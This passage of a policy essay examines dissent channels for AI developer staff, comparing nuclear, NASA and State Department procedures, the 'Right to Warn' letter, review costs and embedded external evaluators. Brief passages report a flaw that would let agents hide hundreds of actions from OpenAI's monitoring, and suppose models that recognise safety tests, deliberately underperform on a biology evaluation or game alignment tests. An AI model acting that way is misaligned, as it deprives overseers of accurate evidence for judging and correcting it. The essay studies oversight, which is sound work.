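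When a House committee demanded the Kabul message in 2023, Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected Congress to read their words. He eventually let committee members see a version with the names removed. Secrecy may well encourage candour, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the department takes its dissenters seriously.

### The procedures compared

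| Feature | NRC's DPO programme | Plant operators | NASA | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Established positions related to the agency's mission | Safety concerns, with or without a violation | Important decisions thought to be against NASA's interests | Substantive foreign policy |
| Independence of the reviewer | Largely independent panel, but the responsible office usually decides | Outside the chain of command, but employed by the operator | Higher management, with separate technical authorities | Advisers to the Secretary of State |
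| Duty to answer | Written decision with reasons | Varies by operator | Decision given to the dissenter | Substantive reply |
| Appeal | One level, for employees only | No standard appeal, but the NRC takes concerns directly | As far as the Administrator | None |
| Protection | Ban on reprisal and federal law | Federal law, mainly for alleged violations | Ban on retribution and federal law | Ban on reprisal; federal law generally excludes pure policy disagreement |

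An AI developer could adopt much of the NRC's procedure without any new law. It could agree with the employee, in writing, on the question to be reviewed, let her nominate a member of the review panel, and give reasons for its decision that address her evidence. The evaluator could then nominate someone who understands how models recognise tests, and the panel would have to decide whether the model she tested had done so. The NRC manages this with a staff of about 2,800 as of 2020 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). A large developer should be able to find three competent people who did not work on a release, though a small one might have to look outside the company.

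A developer could also attach any unresolved dissent to the papers on which its executives or board approve a release. This would take almost no effort and would address the failure that the Challenger commission found. The evaluator would also not have to rely on a compliance officer to pass her concern upwards.

Reviews would need to be faster at an AI developer. A reactor runs for decades, so a ruling that takes a year can still be useful. A developer may release a model within weeks, and if it publishes the weights, it can't take them back. A review that ends after such a release can only help with the next model. The NRC's new targets are closer to what a developer would need, but nobody yet knows whether a good panel can meet them.

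Nuclear and space reviewers can rely on engineering standards that AI developers don't yet have. Peck's panel could compare estimates of ground shaking with an existing analysis of what the plant could withstand. No equally settled method exists for turning a test transcript into the probability of a biological attack. A panel might agree with the evaluator that the test was flawed and still disagree about whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%. NASA's lesson about the burden of proof is also harder to apply to AI, because a company would first need some agreement about what counts as proof that a model is safe.

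Other parts of these procedures depend on government. NRC staff have an Inspector General, and federal law may protect them when they warn of a substantial and specific danger. Outsiders can request the staff's case files under the Freedom of Information Act. A private developer could promise similar things in employment contracts and pay for an outside audit, but it would be choosing its own auditor. The Millstone order depended on a regulator that could keep the reactors shut, and no American agency has that power over an AI developer that treats its dissenters badly.

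## Proposals to make risk judgments reportable

Employees of AI companies have asked for something like the nuclear regulator's dissent programme since at least June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) called on developers to let staff raise concerns about risk whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees.

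### What the letter asked for

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. Confidentiality agreements made this worse, because an employee who obeyed one could raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring the problem.

They asked each company to commit to four principles:

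1. It will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by interfering with equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with those recipients or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
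4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, defines a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. This definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity. It would cover the evaluator who sees a 3% chance of a deadly attack, but also a colleague who puts the chance at one in a million.

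OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most progress on non-disparagement, and less on giving staff a way to reach the board and independent experts. At OpenAI, Compliance still decides whether a board committee hears of a safety concern, and the company's policy names no independent expert body that staff may approach.

The principle on publishing confidential information is the hardest to apply. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but they didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If a company considers an objection carefully and rejects it, the employee and the company may disagree about whether the process worked.

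European whistleblower law partly solves this problem with time limits. OpenAI explains in its appendix for EU staff that the law may protect a public disclosure if someone has already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in the time allowed, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. People can still argue about what counts as appropriate, but a failure to respond by the deadline is easy to prove. A company could promise a similar deadline for concerns about risk, which the EU directive mostly doesn't cover.

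### Why company policy is a poor boundary

One possible compromise is to protect reports of dangerous conduct only when the conduct also violates the company's own policies. A group of experts advising California on frontier AI seemed to suggest this in a draft report. Bullock and Arnold objected in April 2025, in comments they present as their own views rather than LawAI's. They argued that such a law would discourage companies from writing strict policies.

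Suppose two developers each release a model without checking whether it recognised its safety tests. The first has a framework that requires the check, and the second has never mentioned it. Under the compromise, the law protects an employee who reports the first developer but not one who reports the second. The first developer could end that protection by deleting the requirement, without making the release any safer.

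The logic is sound, but nobody has measured the strength of the incentive to keep frameworks vague. Companies have other reasons to keep them vague, including SB 53's fines for breaking them. When Anthropic turned several of its commitments into goals in February 2026, it cited its competitors, not whistleblowers. Protecting reports of danger would reduce the incentive but not remove it, because employees of the developer with the stricter framework would still have more violations to report.

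Bullock and Arnold prefer a test based on how serious and likely the danger is, as in the federal and Illinois statutes. They also cite a 2025 Colorado bill that covered substantial risks to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". California has a further reason to choose such a test, because its Labor Code already protects employees who report lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold thought a new law for AI employees there would probably be redundant unless it covered more than lawbreaking.

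### Are risk judgments too vague to review?

Someone who receives a report that a model is dangerous may not know how to begin assessing it if there is no rule to check it against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how models score on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game those tests. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree.

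This is a serious difficulty, but it applies equally to the company's belief that the model is safe. Developers judge whether a model is safe whenever they release one, and Anthropic has conceded that some of its own judgments are subjective. If the evidence is too weak to assess an employee's warning, it is also too weak to justify much confidence in the release.

People can disagree with a company about risk precisely enough for the company to answer them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That conclusion is hedged, and it took a team with unusual access to reach it, but Anthropic can respond to it with evidence.

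A reporting channel could ask employees to be similarly specific by naming the decision they object to, describing the harm, attaching their evidence, and saying what would change their minds. The evaluator might write that the model mentions in several transcripts that it is being tested, and ask the company to repeat the test without the clues. She might add that she will withdraw her concern if the score stays near 41%. A reviewer could act on this without deciding whether the chance of an attack is 3% or 0.3%.

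Some concerns will never fit such a form. For example, an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can't propose a test that her company could run within a week.

### What it would cost to review everything

A channel that accepts every concern might overwhelm its reviewers. Suppose employees raise 100 concerns a year, each takes 10 hours to review, and 2 reveal an error that the company can correct. Suppose also that a filter admitting only alleged violations would let through 20 concerns, including 1 of those 2.

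| | All concerns | Alleged violations only |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns reviewed | 100 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors found | 2 | 1 |
| Hours per error found | 500 | 200 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 1 |

With the filter, the company finds one error for every 200 hours of review instead of every 500, but it misses an error that it would find by reviewing the other 80 concerns. That review would take 800 hours, so the company should do it if correcting the error is worth more than 800 hours of work.

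If an hour of review costs *w* and the missed error has an expected cost of *C*, reviewing everything costs 1,000*w* and the filter costs 200*w* + *C*. The open channel is therefore cheaper when *C* is greater than 800*w*, which is $160,000 at $200 an hour.

If the missed error would only waste $20,000 of computing time, the filter is better. If the error is a flaw in a safeguard that creates a 1% chance of $100 million in damage, its expected cost is $1 million, about six times the cost of finding it. But the company pays for the review, while other people may suffer most of the damage. A company that counts only its own losses could sensibly choose the filter even when the open channel would be better for the public.

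The answer also depends on how employees respond. If they submitted 300 concerns through an open channel and reviewers still found only 2 errors, finding the second error would take 2,800 additional hours, and the break-even point would rise to $560,000. The filter might also save less time than it seems to. If employees rewrote 40 of the 80 excluded concerns as alleged violations, reviewers would spend another 400 hours on them.

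A quick first look might work better than either approach. If reviewers spent one hour on each concern and the other nine hours only on the 30 that looked most serious, they would need 370 hours, or 185 per error if both errors are among the 30. But if the first look discards one of the errors, the company will have spent 370 hours to find as many errors as the filter might have found in 200. The reviewers would have to choose the 30 by the quality of the evidence, not by the company's estimate of the risk.

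Even 1,000 hours is only a little over half of one person's working year, which a large developer can afford to pay for. Specialists' time is harder to find, because the few people who understand a dangerous biology test may also be preparing the release, and a concern is most likely to arrive when they are busiest.

### Whose decision is it?

Managers may also object that a review reopens decisions that are theirs to make. OpenAI wants staff to discuss most safety concerns during their normal work, partly because resolving them takes a lot of context. It calls these conversations "a core part of how we build safe AI".

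This argument has considerable merit. A reviewer from another department may miss something that everyone on the team knows, and someone has to be able to settle disputes. If every researcher who lost a dispute could demand a new review, teams would have to repeat each debate.

A company can review a decision without giving it to someone else. At the nuclear regulator, the dissent panel gives advice, and a manager still makes the decision. A developer could allow one review per decision, reopen it only for new evidence, and let the release go ahead unless the person in charge chooses to wait. Its managers would have to consider the objection but would otherwise keep nearly all their freedom to decide.

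If the evaluator and her managers disagree about how large the risk is, an expert can examine the evidence and may find that one side made a mistake. But more expertise won't settle whether the risk is acceptable when they already agree on its size. Managers are responsible for the company, but the people who might die in an attack don't work there and never agreed to the risk. The evaluator has no mandate from those people either. This is a reason to take the question to the board or a public authority rather than let the managers or the evaluator make the final decision.

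### Do wider channels spread secrets?

Each additional person who hears a concern could leak it. The Right to Warn letter accepts that companies have legitimate secrets. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. By his definition, the evaluator could explain what is wrong with the test without revealing a trade secret.

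The distinction doesn't resolve every case. Her transcripts might include real instructions for making a pathogen, which nobody should circulate even if they have no commercial value. Sometimes the secret itself is the source of the danger, as it was for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who were worried about a model's architecture.

Companies can reduce the problem by choosing recipients who can keep secrets. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). No recipient is perfectly secure. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

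Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for sharing what it learns with the right officials. This would make leaks to competitors less of a concern for companies and give employees more reason to think someone would use their information. They also argue that a government should build this capacity early because nobody knows which risks it will have to handle. The office would need technical staff, however, because otherwise nobody there would understand the warnings.

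A report that someone broke the law can contain just as many trade secrets as a report that a model is dangerous, so the fear of leaks is a better reason to send reports to careful recipients than to limit what people can report.

### What each design would add

A separate review track for safety concerns, like OpenAI's, gives the evaluator a place to raise her concern, but it helps her little if Compliance can close the review without answering her question.

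A promise of a written reply would help her more. The company should respond to her evidence by saying whether it thinks the model recognised the test, and why. If each reply took two hours to write, answering 100 concerns would take another 200 hours. The deadline for replying should depend on the release date, because a 30-day deadline is useless if the model comes out in ten days. If the company could not answer in time, it could tell whoever approves the release that the question is still open.

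An appeal to a board committee would matter if the reply were evasive or wrong. The evaluator should be able to start the appeal herself, without asking Compliance to escalate it. If one in ten of the 100 employees appealed, the committee would have ten cases a year, which seems manageable. But directors usually rely on executives for technical advice, so a committee without its own expert might ask the people who rejected her concern whether they had been right.

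An outside recipient has no launch date to protect, so it is the most useful option when the person reporting distrusts the company's leaders. But it knows less about the model than an internal one and can act only through the powers that a law or contract gives it.

She could also get advice before deciding whether to report. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without including confidential information. The evaluator might ask how much a model's score could fall if the model recognised that it was being tested, and how to check. If the experts told her that the effect was usually trivial, she could drop the matter. If they shared her worry, she would have a better argument and would probably be more willing to report it.

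The service's experts can't see her transcripts, so they can tell her whether her reasoning is plausible, but not whether this model hid its ability. Their advice doesn't oblige her employer to act. She would also need to phrase her question carefully, since a detailed one could identify her.

If a developer adopted only one of these designs, a written reply before the release would probably bring the most benefit for the effort. It would make someone engage with the evidence and leave a record for a later appeal or complaint. But it would fail if the company were determined not to listen, which is why the letter's signatories wanted an independent organisation as well.

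### Evaluators inside the companies

Since summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have brought independent evaluators into their offices. These evaluators understand the technology, can see confidential evidence and have agreed to protect it, so they resemble the independent organisation requested in the letter. But the companies invited them to assess models and safeguards, not to receive employees' concerns.

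From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI ran a pilot in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested how it monitors its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

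The pilot is encouraging because two outsiders turned a general worry about monitoring into specific evidence within three weeks. It was less suited to private warnings because OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it.

Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

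On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the pilot and the Anthropic arrangement with the terms for Apollo, which has described them in the most detail.

| | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
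| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Pre-approved staff; the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Notable limits | Escorts on site; devices stayed on the premises | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal Slack |
| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | No company veto; METR may criticise redactions | Reports with redactions; claims from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

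### What may employees tell them?

Anthropic's staff have the most freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the company is encouraging employees to share information with the METR team. An employee who thinks an evaluation is flawed could apparently show METR the results, which aren't in the excluded categories. But an employee who thought the model's architecture was dangerous, like the researchers OpenAI dismissed, could not explain the details.

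In the biology case, the evaluator could ask METR, which has employee-like access, whether the model recognised the test. Anthropic has given the review of biological risks to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. The evaluator could ask SecureBio how much a misleading score would matter, but SecureBio conducts narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it would have less power than METR to tell the public what it concluded. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review.

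At OpenAI, it matters more who is speaking. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That makes Apollo a poor choice for someone who wants to keep her concern from her employer. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally.

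Avoiding these rules would be risky for her. OpenAI's reporting policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. A private message to an assessor could therefore lead to an investigation of her before anyone has investigated the model.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

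Some caution is reasonable in a new programme, especially when a company fears that evaluators will pass its secrets to competitors. But a manager who helps choose which employees may speak to an assessor could leave out an employee who has an objection, even without meaning to.

### Can they act on a concern?

An embedded evaluator can investigate a concern only if the agreed scope allows it. OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That scope would plausibly cover a model that deliberately did badly on a biology test, but not a general dispute about biological risk. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

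Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The assessors might therefore be no more useful to an employee reporting an ordinary violation than to one reporting a risk judgment. The projects also serve different audiences. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

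None of these arrangements gives the evaluators power to stop a release. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about access but overstates the evaluators' authority. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR has to persuade Anthropic or embarrass it.

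METR can do the latter because Anthropic cannot veto its publications. It may also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promises to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish a claim based on a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

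Publication may still come too late to affect a release. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. The public may also see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

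Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up research would help other developers speed up too and increase the danger, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. He added that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat the reports METR makes from inside the company.

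Evaluators also depend on access from the companies they criticise. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity or rely on it financially, but it still chooses which ones get access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied on access to the most capable internal models at four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation that needs such access again has a reason to be tactful, even if it never suppresses a finding.

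An employee needs to be able to speak to an evaluator without her managers present. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Press accounts of the final terms don't say whether Anthropic agreed to this. They also don't mention any duty for METR to respond to an employee who raises a concern, or any specific protection for her if a manager objects to the conversation.

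A developer could provide these protections itself by naming the evaluators as permitted recipients in its reporting policy, extending its ban on retaliation to cover conversations with them, and letting staff contact them privately. SB 53 does not list embedded evaluators among its recognised recipients, so until a developer does this, an employee in California who takes a concern to an evaluator should also report it to a recipient the law recognises.
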